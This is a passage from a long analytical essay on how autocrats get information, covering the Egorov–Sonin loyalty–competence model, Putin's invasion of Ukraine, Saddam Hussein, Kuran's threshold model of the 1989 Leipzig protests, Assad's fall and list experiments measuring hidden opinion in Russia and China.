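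Rulers can avoid this if each expects the others to show mercy. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. Egorov and Sonin show that mutual mercy is possible only under some conditions, while repression by every ruler is always possible. Egorov said in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that handing over power every ten years had kept Chinese presidents from going too far down this path, until Xi Jinping removed term limits.

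This model offers the clearest available mechanism for the claim that errors compound, but it shows less than Egorov's description of it suggests. He described a continuing spiral to Kellogg Insight, in which bad advice causes problems that make the ruler more paranoid and more repressive. That feedback is plausible, but the model does not include it. A ruler's record in the model is either clean or not, so advice gets worse after the first execution and then stays equally bad.

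Egorov and Sonin also make the link to Ukraine outside their equations. They write that repression ultimately raises the chance of a fatal mistake, but in their formula a ruler with more to lose picks the adviser who makes his fall less likely. Their stronger argument concerns decisions where nobody around the ruler would gain by lying. In those cases, an adviser of precision 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time and one of precision 0.9 only 10%. They put the invasion in this category because they blame it on an inner circle that failed to warn Putin, not on treason.

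### Evidence for the theory

Studies of appointments support the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Daniel Mattingly (2024) examined more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when the main threat was domestic, and gave more weight to competence when it was foreign. But a ruler can sometimes have both qualities. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that economic growth improved the promotion prospects of Chinese provincial leaders mainly if they had ties to a top leader. A ruler has less reason to fear ability in someone he trusts for other reasons. An adviser with nothing to gain from the next ruler would remove the trade-off, which is one attraction of AI advisers.

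There is weaker evidence that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their tenure, a claim for which Egorov and Sonin cite Timothy Besley and Kudamatsu (2009). That pattern could arise because bad policies bring rulers down. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died unexpectedly, and found that individual leaders affect growth most where nothing constrains them. This shows that autocrats matter, but not that their advisers get worse. Some rulers also improve late in life. Franco brought able economic reformers into the Spanish government almost two decades after he took power, though repression had fallen sharply by then.

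Putin's career fits the expected order of events. Egorov considers the economic policies of his first term relatively sound. *The Putin Myth* (Stoner 2023) describes how repression grew after he returned to the presidency in 2012, with a law against "foreign agents" and long sentences for protesters, and accelerated in 2021 with the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Over the years Putin also gave high office to old acquaintances and as many as seven former bodyguards. Other scholars argue instead that his long rule removed everyone who could block his decisions, which would produce the same order of events.

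Two facts fit the model less well. Stoner credits Russia with a smart and surprisingly independent central bank governor, so Putin had not filled every post with dull loyalists. Perhaps an able economist posed little threat to him because she had no troops or secret files. Advisers in the model also lie to help an opponent, never to please the ruler, whereas the Fifth Service officers who invented reports were probably protecting their careers, which would have made them unreliable however able they were.

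### Other explanations for the mistake

Foreign experts with no reason to fear Putin also overestimated his army. The CIA and MI6 discovered the invasion plan but were certain Russia would quickly take over Ukraine, according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of an investigation based on more than 100 interviews. The Intercept (2022) suggests that reliance on high-tech surveillance may have kept American analysts from seeing how far corruption had weakened Russian forces. RUSI's article on the FSB surveys also assumed that Russia could defeat the Ukrainian military.

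Repression is therefore not needed to explain the military part of the error, although Putin had less excuse than the CIA because he could inspect his own army. Zabrodskyi and colleagues also think the plan could have worked if the army had carried it out competently. The invasion may have been a reasonable gamble even though it failed. But a reasonable gambler usually prepares for losing, so the lack of a fallback is harder to excuse than the mistaken forecast.

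Ideology is another explanation for the invasion. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Ukrainians saw themselves as sharing a civilization with Russians. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that the invasion required both an imperial ideology, which made Putin want the war, and a regime built around one man, in which nobody examined his reasoning. Sonin notes that the analysts who wrongly predicted peace had judged the costs of war correctly but assumed that Putin had made the same calculation.

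Ideology could have misled Putin about the facts by making him expect Ukrainians to welcome the invasion, and the ten-day plan supports this. It could also have made him want Ukraine so much that he would accept terrible losses. His later conduct supports this second explanation, since by summer 2022 he knew that Ukrainians would fight, yet in September he announced the annexation of four more regions. He may also have continued the war because admitting failure would have endangered him at home.

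The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that free speech doesn't prevent such errors. American intelligence agencies wrongly told President George W. Bush that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. When the army's chief of staff said that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, the deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed his estimate. Egorov and Sonin answer that the military operation went as planned and the war never threatened stability in the United States. That argument concerns the consequences of the error and doesn't show that Bush was better informed than Putin. The clearer difference is that an American government commission later publicly called the agencies' judgements "dead wrong".

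### Saddam Hussein's war

The United States captured Saddam Hussein's files and many of his officials in 2003, so researchers know more about his expectations than about Putin's. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray drew on both for *Saddam's Delusions* (2006). They found that Saddam expected France and Russia to stop the war through the United Nations. He thought that if the Americans attacked anyway, they would be unwilling to accept heavy casualties and would stop short of Baghdad.

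Saddam feared a coup or an uprising more than an invasion, so he did not destroy bridges that his troops might need to reach rebels, and the Americans used them. He gave command of the Special Republican Guard, which protected Baghdad, to a cousin whom fellow officers considered too stupid to threaten him and too timid to join a plot. In December 2002 his commanders received a plan to defend the capital in concentric rings. When one general objected, he was told only that Saddam had already approved it. In early April, Saddam's headquarters told its generals that the American advance on Baghdad from the south was a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan.

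The captured generals had a motive to blame Saddam for their defeat, so their stories may exaggerate his folly. Some of his expectations also came from experience. In 1991, the Americans drove his army out of Kuwait but did not go on to Baghdad, and he survived the uprising that followed.

Saddam's appointments match the table closely. He chose commanders who would not overthrow him, and they didn't, but they were little use against a foreign army. Even good commanders could not have defeated the United States, but better information might have persuaded him that the threat was real while he could still make concessions. Egorov and Sonin trace his fall to the invasion of Kuwait, though the connection is loose because he ruled for another twelve years after his defeat there.

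### The war and the regime in 2026

After the attack on Kyiv failed, Putin's army concentrated on the Donbas in eastern Ukraine and did better there until summer, so his misjudgement did not lead straight to a series of larger ones. But Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the Russian military still rewarded dishonest reports and kept reinforcing failed attacks until someone higher up changed the orders.

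Putin was slow to punish those who had misled him. According to RFE/RL, American officials had seen no evidence by August 2022 that he had held anyone to account. In 2024 he replaced Shoigu as defence minister with Andrei Belousov, an economist. Belousov was an able administrator, and because he had no following in the army, he was the kind of competent official who is least dangerous to a ruler.

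The regime has so far survived the war, as well as a mutiny in June 2023 in which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow but turned back within a day. Egorov and Sonin write that every war of conquest on this scale in the past century ended in defeat for the aggressor, with serious consequences at home. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 seems to contradict this, unless it counts as a civil war.

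The war was still going on at the start of September 2026. In late August the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, went to Moscow and urged Russia's leaders to make a deal soon because their military and economic position was getting worse, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026). He met Naryshkin and the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, who both held the same posts when the war began. Putin had set aside time to see Ratcliffe but cancelled after hearing his message. The story comes from one unnamed source. If it is true, Putin's officials passed on the bad news on this occasion, since he had heard the warning before he cancelled.

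## East Germany 1989: hidden discontent and sudden collapse

Ceauşescu and Putin both misjudged how people would behave once others resisted. The economist Timur Kuran thinks that any ruler or opposition can make this mistake, and that it explains why revolutions surprise people. His main example is the fall of Communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. East Germany's collapse is hard to explain by its rulers' ignorance, because the secret police, the Stasi, watched the population exceptionally closely. At the start of September 1989 a protest of a thousand people was a notable event there, and ten weeks later the Berlin Wall was open.

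### The cost of lying

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which is what she wants, from her public preference, which is what she says she wants. He calls it preference falsification when fear or social pressure makes the two differ.

A person who dislikes the government may lose her job or go to prison if she joins the opposition in public, though the risk falls as more people join. If she keeps praising the government, she loses self-respect, and she loses more of it the more she dislikes the government. She changes sides in public when this loss becomes worse for her than the risk of punishment.

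Suppose that lying about her views causes a teacher 3 units of misery. Protesting alone would cause her 10, and this falls by 1 for every tenth of the population already protesting. Once 70% are protesting, joining them is no worse for her than lying, so her threshold is 70%. If the party keeps her son out of university and lying comes to cause her 5 units, her threshold drops to 50%. It would also drop to 50% if she were no angrier but the government became more lenient, so that protesting alone caused her only 8.

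The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots, defining a person's threshold as the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, Kuran (1989) applied the idea to revolutions, arguing that a privately hated regime can look unshakeable even if a minor shock would destroy its support.

### A country of ten people

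Kuran's example is a country of ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

Person 1 protests whatever the others do, so 10% of the country is protesting. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the protest stops there. Now suppose that an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers person 2's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins person 1, and the protest grows to 20%. That is enough for person 3, who brings the total to 30%, which is enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. The protest reaches 90%, and only person 10 stays loyal.

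The first two rows of the table are Kuran's example. The other two are variations on it.

| Thresholds | Average | Protest stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 18 | 10% |

In the third row, person 2 is as angry as in the second, but person 3 is slightly more cautious, and the protest fizzles out. In the fourth row, everyone else would march if two people went first, but only one does.

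A visitor to the first country or the fourth sees one protester and nine people who seem content. To predict what will happen, he would need to know all ten thresholds to within a few points. People hide their thresholds from the police, and person 2 may not know her own until she loses her temper. Even a secret ballot would show only how many people dislike the government, not how many others must be protesting before each of them joins.

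### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

In Leipzig, East Germany's second city, a small congregation had met at St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country with free people, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). Western reporters in town for a trade fair filmed Stasi men tearing the banners down. Police arrested dozens of people on the next two Mondays.

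The table gives commonly cited estimates of turnout after that. Nobody counted carefully, and estimates for the largest crowds differ by as much as 100,000 in a city of about half a million.

| Monday | Turnout | What had happened since the last demonstration listed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | Hungary opened its border, and thousands of East Germans left through it |
| 2 October | 10,000–20,000 | East Germans in the West German embassy in Prague won permission to leave |
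| 9 October | 70,000 | Police beat and arrested protesters on the state's 40th anniversary |
| 16 October | 110,000–120,000 | The security forces had let the last march pass |
| 23 October | 225,000–300,000 | The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, with Egon Krenz |
| 30 October | 300,000–350,000 | Krenz promised changes |
| 6 November | 400,000–500,000 | The government published a draft travel law that few people liked |
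| 13 November | 150,000–200,000 | The Berlin Wall opened |

The outcome was most in doubt on 9 October. The local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander offering to stop the protests "weapon in hand", and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, telephoned Krenz in Berlin for instructions but got no decision. With 70,000 people approaching, he told the forces to pull back unless the crowd attacked them. By the time Krenz rang back to approve, most of the marchers had gone by.

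Kuran's thresholds don't explain Hackenberg's decision. Slantchev and Matush object that cascade theories leave out the state, which could disperse the first small protests before anyone else joined. The East German police had obeyed orders to break up protests before, though some Leipzig militiamen refused to turn out on 9 October. The thresholds may explain why the crowd grew so fast that week, but the marchers were safe only because nobody in authority was willing to order an attack.

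Slantchev and Matush also ask why the regime's supporters didn't come out to defend it. The party had more than two million members, and several hundred of them filled the pews of St Nicholas that afternoon on party orders, but they didn't organize a rival march. Slantchev and Matush suggest that supporters are slower to act than opponents because the government survives if everybody stays at home.

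### How a crowd informs people

In Kuran's account, a growing crowd mainly makes joining safer. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) that people also learn about their government from the crowd. She studied five cycles of Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, 42 in all. A woman whose brother is in prison for a joke may think he was unlucky. If thousands of people march, she learns that many others have had similar experiences and that the government is worse than she had thought.

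What people learn from a protest depends on how many marchers they expected. In a town of 10,000 adults, for example, 500 committed dissidents might march every week, while the other 9,500 march only if the government has treated them badly. If the government is tolerable, it has treated 5% of them badly, and about 975 people march in total. If it is vicious, it has treated 20% of them badly, and about 2,400 march. When 2,400 people march, everyone in town can therefore tell that the government is vicious, and those who stayed at home have a reason to join the next week. When 975 march, everyone can tell that the government is tolerable, even though 475 of the marchers are not dissidents.

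Lohmann's related paper *Rationality Revolution Revolt* uses a similar model to conclude that the political effect of a protest depends on the difference between actual and expected turnout. It also finds that people discount extremists, whom they expect to protest anyway, and that a protest succeeds only if moderates join it. This would explain why official newspapers called the marchers rowdies, a claim that was harder to believe once readers had colleagues and neighbours in the crowd.

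The fall in turnout after 6 November fits Lohmann's account better than Kuran's, but it is weak evidence for hers. Marching carried almost no risk once the Wall had opened, so if only fear had kept people away, the crowds should have kept growing. Instead, they shrank by more than half. Lohmann writes that the demonstrations slowly died out as there was less left for them to reveal. But Leipzigers had also won the right to travel, and many were using it, which could explain the smaller crowds.

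The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues that Lohmann's assumptions are unrealistic and that surveys of the protesters are a better guide. Surveys from 1990 indicate that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime, which may be why they took the risk. Lohmann answers that in a model where people weigh what they would lose and gain by contributing to a public good, protest can occur without anyone overestimating their chances. Protesters surveyed so soon after winning a revolution may also have remembered more confidence than they had felt.

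### What the Stasi reported

By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and as many as 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or about one employee or informant for every 59.

The Stasi knew the opposition well. In a report of 1 June 1989, it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members, and it regarded 60 of those members as a hard core. These figures were probably close to the truth, but they were almost useless for predicting the October protests, because most of the people who marched then did not belong to any opposition group. In Kuran's terms, the Stasi knew a great deal about person 1 but very little about persons 2 to 9, who had not yet done anything to attract its attention.

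Stasi officers reported discontent too. The historians Armin Mitter and Stefan Wolle published many of the documents in 1990, including the minutes of a meeting on 31 August 1989. At that meeting Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like the workers' revolt of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel from Gera said it was not, because the Stasi existed to prevent one. The commander from Leipzig said the mood there was bad, but assured Mielke that the situation was firmly under control. An analysis of 9 September listed people's stated reasons for leaving the country, including shortages, poor medical care, travel restrictions, obstructive officials and news reports that contradicted what everyone could see.

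These officers told Mielke about the discontent but exaggerated their ability to control it, which their careers depended on. Andreas Glaeser, who interviewed former officers and dissidents for *Political Epistemics* (2011), finds that the Stasi was always well informed about what dissidents were doing but never properly understood why people became dissidents. An officer who blamed Western agents for the discontent could make the same mistake as Ceauşescu even if his reports were accurate.

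The party leadership received less of this information than Mielke did. The historian Jens Gieseke has found that the Stasi sent the leadership far fewer reports on the public mood after Honecker took power in 1971. Honecker also closed the party's own opinion research institute in 1979. After his fall, he told interviewers that he had never paid much attention to the Stasi's reports because he could find the same things in the Western media. If that was true, he believed neither source even though they agreed.

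Gerhard Schürer, the head of the planning commission, warned Honecker in 1988 that the country was living beyond its means, but the Politburo member in charge of the economy had his proposals rejected. Schürer repeated the warning to Krenz's Politburo at the end of October 1989. He said that just stopping the foreign debt from growing would require cutting living standards by 25 to 30%, which would make the country ungovernable.

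In *Dictatorship and information*, Martin Dimitrov (2023) argues, drawing mainly on Bulgaria and China, that Communist rulers built institutions to solve the dictator's dilemma. They gathered information through the secret police, the party, journalists who wrote confidential reports, and citizens' letters of complaint. East Germany had all of these too. If Dimitrov is right, a Communist government could know a great deal about its people's grievances and still fall.

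The East German leaders had few good ways to use what they knew. They could not afford to raise living standards. They could not let people travel without losing workers they needed, which was why they had built the Wall in 1961. And they were no longer sure of Soviet help. Soviet tanks had put down the 1953 uprising, but in October 1989 the more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Slantchev and Matush see little evidence that the loss of Soviet backing brought these governments down, and point out that Soviet soldiers did fire on protesters in Lithuania when ordered to. But Lithuania was still part of the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev had not interfered when the Polish and Hungarian Communists gave up their monopoly on power. Krenz had good reason to think he would have to deal with the consequences of a massacre alone.

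Honecker was ill for most of the summer and recovering from surgery while thousands of people left through Hungary. No other leader was willing to make important decisions without him, so the government would probably have reacted slowly even to perfect reports. *‘In our District, the State Is Secure’* (2005), which uses Stasi documents to follow the events of 1989 in the small district of Perleberg, accepts the three causes that most historians name: the regime's collapse from within, changes abroad and pressure from the public. Of these, better surveillance might have measured only the public pressure.

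### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Most East Germans said they had not expected the revolution of 1989. In early 1990, Kuran persuaded a West German polling institute to ask them whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and another 18% said yes, but not so fast. Almost all the rest said it had surprised them completely. West Germans did little better at predicting events. In 1989, 6% of them "absolutely" and 17% "probably" expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. The combined 23% was more than three times the 1983 total.

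Specialists were better at identifying the causes of unrest than at predicting its outcome. Slantchev and Matush cite analysts who had noticed falling consumption and worsening social conditions since the late 1970s and who forecast popular upheavals by the mid-1980s. Most of them assumed that the governments would use force and win, as they had in 1953, 1956, 1968 and 1981. In May 1988 American intelligence rated the chance of a serious challenge to party control in Eastern Europe over the next five years as between remote and low. The Russian dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in 1969 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He missed the date of its collapse by only seven years, but he had expected a war with China to cause it.

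Kuran's theory gives little help in predicting when a revolution will happen, as his own record shows. *Sparks and Prairie Fires* came out in April 1989, seven months before the Wall opened, and its main cases were the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. He regards this limit as an implication of the theory, and in 1991 he predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. Kuran (1995) returned to the claim in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, part of a journal symposium on prediction. The same issue included an article on the Soviet collapse by Randall Collins. His 1980 forecast does not contradict Kuran, because Collins saw the strain on the Soviet Union without knowing what would trigger its collapse.

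Kuran's theory is difficult to refute because it predicts that revolutions will come as a surprise. A regime's fall can be explained by low thresholds among its people, and its survival by somebody's threshold being a little too high, but nobody can check either explanation beforehand. The theory would be easier to test if it identified the regimes most at risk, which confidential surveys can sometimes help to do. Surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig found that the share of apprentices who identified strongly with East Germany fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth by October 1988. A leader who took those results seriously would have known that the danger was growing, even if he could not have predicted when the regime would fall.

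There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that revolutions are as unpredictable as the ten-person example suggests. Kuran's people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people be slightly erratic instead. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage protesting in the previous round, the chance that she protests is

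1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where m says how strictly she follows her threshold. With m at 0.2, somebody with a threshold of 20 has a 12% chance of joining when only 10% are protesting. People who have joined can also drop out.

In a very large country with the thresholds in the first row of the table, the protest no longer stops at 10%, because a few people with thresholds of 20 join too early and bring in others. The protest takes about 15 rounds to grow from 10% to 20%, passes 80% about 16 rounds later, and settles near 90%. The other three countries in the table also end up at 90% or more. Small differences between the countries now affect how long the uprising takes, but not whether it happens. Macy and Evtushenko find that this effect is stronger in larger groups, and suggest that it may help explain the Soviet collapse and the Arab Spring.

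Their result overstates how certain a hated regime is to fall in the long run. The police would act during the 15 rounds in which the protest is small, and arresting the early joiners would raise everyone else's threshold. The calculation still explains why a decline can look like stability for a long time and then like a sudden collapse, without any major event in between.

Accidents also affected the timing. On the evening of 9 November, the Politburo member Günter Schabowski read out new travel rules at a press conference. Nobody had told him that they were to take effect the next day, and when a reporter asked when they would start, he said immediately, as far as he knew. Crowds went to the crossing points in Berlin, and the guards, who had no orders, eventually opened the gates.

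### Damascus, December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell even faster. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within three days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December. By then Assad was on his way to Russia. The Arab League had readmitted his government eighteen months earlier because its members thought he had won the civil war.

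Assad's fall resembled 1989 in its speed and surprise, but hidden public discontent did not cause it. Syrians had shown their discontent openly in 2011, when huge crowds demanded that he go. His army shot at them and then fought a civil war that killed around half a million people. Few observers knew in 2024 that the army would no longer fight. Its conscripts earned a few tens of dollars a month, and officers took bribes to let men stay at home, so units were much smaller than their commanders' lists showed. Assad raised soldiers' pay by 50% a week after the attack began. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him.

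Kuran's arithmetic can also describe an army. A soldier is fairly safe staying at his position if he expects his comrades to stay, but if he expects them to run, he is safer running first. Each town that fell without a fight gave the next garrison more reason to leave. Assad tried to stop this with a lie. Reuters reported that on 7 December he told about 30 army and security chiefs that Russian help was on its way, although Moscow had shown no willingness to intervene again.

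A ruler worried about a crowd like the one in Leipzig needs to know what ordinary people will do when they see their neighbours marching. Assad needed to know whether badly paid soldiers would risk their lives for him, and his muster rolls were unreliable. The East German leaders never found out whether their troops would have fired on 70,000 people, because no one gave the order to shoot.

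## Russia and China: measuring the opinions people hide

East Germans who disliked their government mostly kept quiet until they saw other people marching. Political scientists now try to estimate how many people are hiding such views while a ruler is still in power. They have found signs of hidden opposition in Russia and China but disagree about how much there is, partly because their main method has faults.

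### How a list experiment works

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people support the president in a country where it is risky to oppose him. She divides her respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like football", and each person reports how many he agrees with, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I support the president". With five people in each group, the answers might be:

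| | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Three statements | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.2 |
| Four statements | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.8 |

Because she formed the groups at random, people in both should like football about equally. The difference of 0.6 therefore comes from the added statement, and about 60% of people support the president. If 80% say they support him when she asks directly, about 20% are hiding their views. But she can't tell whether any particular person who answered "two" is a supporter.

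This protection fails at the extremes. A person in the second group who agrees with nothing has to answer "none", which reveals that he doesn't support the president. If he is afraid, he may answer "one" instead.

The method also needs many people, because answers vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the president. With 800 people in each group and a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers) of 1, the margin of error is

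1.96 × √(1/800 + 1/800) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 1,600 people has a margin of about 2 points. To match that with a list, the pollster would have to interview about 40,000.

### How popular is Putin?

In early 2015, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments to measure support for Vladimir Putin. They concluded in *Is Putin's popularity real* (2016) that about 80% of Russians supported him, close to what ordinary polls showed. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work between 2020 and 2022 and became less certain, as they explain in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (2023).

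One of their lists named three party leaders who posed no real threat to Putin. In January 2015, people shown only these names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people also shown Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported him, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. A second list, with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79%. Both differences from the direct result were within the margin of error.

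The result assumes that people who support nobody are willing to answer "none". If everyone in the second group who answered "one" actually supported nobody, Putin's support was only 44 to 47%. This is an extreme assumption, since 20 to 27% of respondents said, when asked directly, that they supported Putin and nobody else on the list.

People also undercount the items on a list. In March 2015, respondents supported an average of 1.28 of the three party leaders when interviewers asked about each one separately, but reported only 1.13 when they counted them on a list, a loss of 0.05 per name. At that rate, a list of three names would lose 0.15 and a list that adds Putin would lose 0.20, so subtracting the first average from the second would understate Putin's support by 5 percentage points. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation.

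To find out how much of the gap the method itself produced, the researchers ran the same experiment on figures whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Any gap for Castro should come from the method, not from fear. The table gives some of their results, including those for Alexei Navalny, whom it was risky to support.

| | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
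|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny, February 2021 | 20% | 15–21% | −1 to 5 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The 2021 gap for Putin may not mean that about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition to him, because the gap for Castro was just as big. Few Russians can have been afraid to admit that they disliked a dead foreign leader.

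In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's. Fear might explain the difference, but each gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference has a margin of about 12 if the errors are independent. The true effect of fear could be anything from nothing to 19 points. The choice of harmless items also affected the estimate of Putin's support, which was 63% when the list named other politicians and 55% when Frye and colleagues replaced them with statements about reading newspapers and being satisfied with one's income.

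Subtracting Castro's gap is valid only if the list method lowers every politician's score equally, but Navalny's score hardly fell. Either the method lowers some politicians' scores more than others, or Navalny was much more popular than Russians would admit. Frye and colleagues think, on balance, that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. They have better evidence that his support rose after the invasion, because the direct and list estimates both rose by about 15 points.

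Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the war soon after it began. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes their list, which included the actions of the armed forces in Ukraine alongside payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. Support was 71% in a direct question and 61% in the list experiment. This ten-point gap is hardly bigger than Castro's in 2015, so it is weak evidence of fear, although lists in online surveys sometimes err in the opposite direction.

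### How many Chinese support their government?

Surveys that ask Chinese citizens directly tend to find that around 90% support the Communist Party. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this figure in two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people chosen to match the census. About 95% of respondents expressed support for Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70% in list experiments. When asked directly, only 8% of those who would not protest gave fear of repression as their reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of all respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting.

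A government that relied on the direct answers would also have misjudged which groups were most loyal. Ethnic minorities professed more support for Xi than the Han majority did, but in the list experiments Han support was about 20 points higher.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed its presidential term limit, and compared their results with an earlier study by Wenfang Tang.

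| Study | Question | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, 2020 | Support for Xi | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

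Tang's gap may be too small because his interviewers met people face to face. Interviewers in surveys like this have seen people count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers. Some of his harmless items were also things that others could check, such as going to a sports match every week.

The largest gaps may be overestimates. If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as Russians did with Castro in 2021, most of the 25 to 30 points would disappear. Carter and her co-authors think the gaps are more likely to be too small, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. They also describe Chinese falsification as nearly three times the Russian level, but they use Russian results from 2015. The Russian gaps in 2021 and 2022 were around 20 points.

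A review of 21 studies by Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor found that people in autocracies overstate their support by 14 points on average. Fear probably doesn't explain all of this. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others exaggerated their trust in the central government more than other people did, so the trust people report may partly reflect politeness.

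In most of these estimates, more than half of respondents still support the government. Removing the term limit is an exception. Among people who took a side in the direct question, 60% said they supported it, but true support was estimated from the list at 37%, with a wide margin of error. Even citizens who trust their government may dislike some of what it does, and a ruler who looks only at his overall rating would miss this.

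### A purge in Shanghai

Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing*, could detect falsification without a list experiment because a national survey happened to be under way when Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's party secretary, was dismissed. Chinese state television announced on the evening of 25 September 2006 that he had been removed for corruption. Chen was popular in the city, and much of the foreign press thought he had lost a power struggle. The survey's interviewers questioned 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and 281 after it.

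Some questions, such as whether "following the government can never be wrong", had an obvious safe answer. Others were less sensitive, such as how happy people were and whether the courts always sided with the government. Jiang and Yang measured how answers to both kinds changed in Shanghai, then subtracted the change in other provinces over the same weeks to remove any national trend.

After the purge, professed support rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Support measured by the less sensitive questions fell by more than half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the ranking to about the 30th percentile. Respondents also professed more support to older interviewers than to younger ones after the purge, but not before it. Jiang and Yang suggest this is because respondents were more likely to take an older person for an official.

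The weak point is that people may be unhappy for reasons other than opposition. Someone who believed the charges might have been upset to learn that a popular leader was corrupt. Jiang and Yang tested this by describing an official's dismissal to people online as either a corruption case or a power struggle, and the answers mostly changed as they had predicted.

If they are right, a poll would have shown Beijing that support in Shanghai was rising when it was actually falling. A ruler can't fix this by subtracting the usual overstatement, say 15 points, from every poll, because the adjusted figures would still show support rising.

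### Russian polls in 2025 and 2026

Recent Russian polls show that a ruler's rating can fall even where criticism is dangerous. The state-owned pollster VTsIOM recorded a 12-point drop in Putin's approval between late December and late April, to 65.6% (Zadorozhnyy, *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology*, 2026). Over those months the economy weakened and the government restricted the internet. VTsIOM then recorded the sharpest weekly fall in his approval since the invasion of Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *Putin’s Job Approval Rating Sees Sharpest Weekly Drop Since Ukraine Invasion*, 2026).

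Declared support for the war has also fallen. When people can decline to answer, about 50% say they support it, down from 62% in spring 2022, according to Re: Russia (2025).

The level of support is harder to establish than the trend. In April, VTsIOM put Putin's approval at 65.6% and the Levada Center put it at 79%, according to Gândul's *Putin a ajuns la cel mai mic grad de popularitate* (2026). Levada also conducts the surveys for Frye and colleagues.

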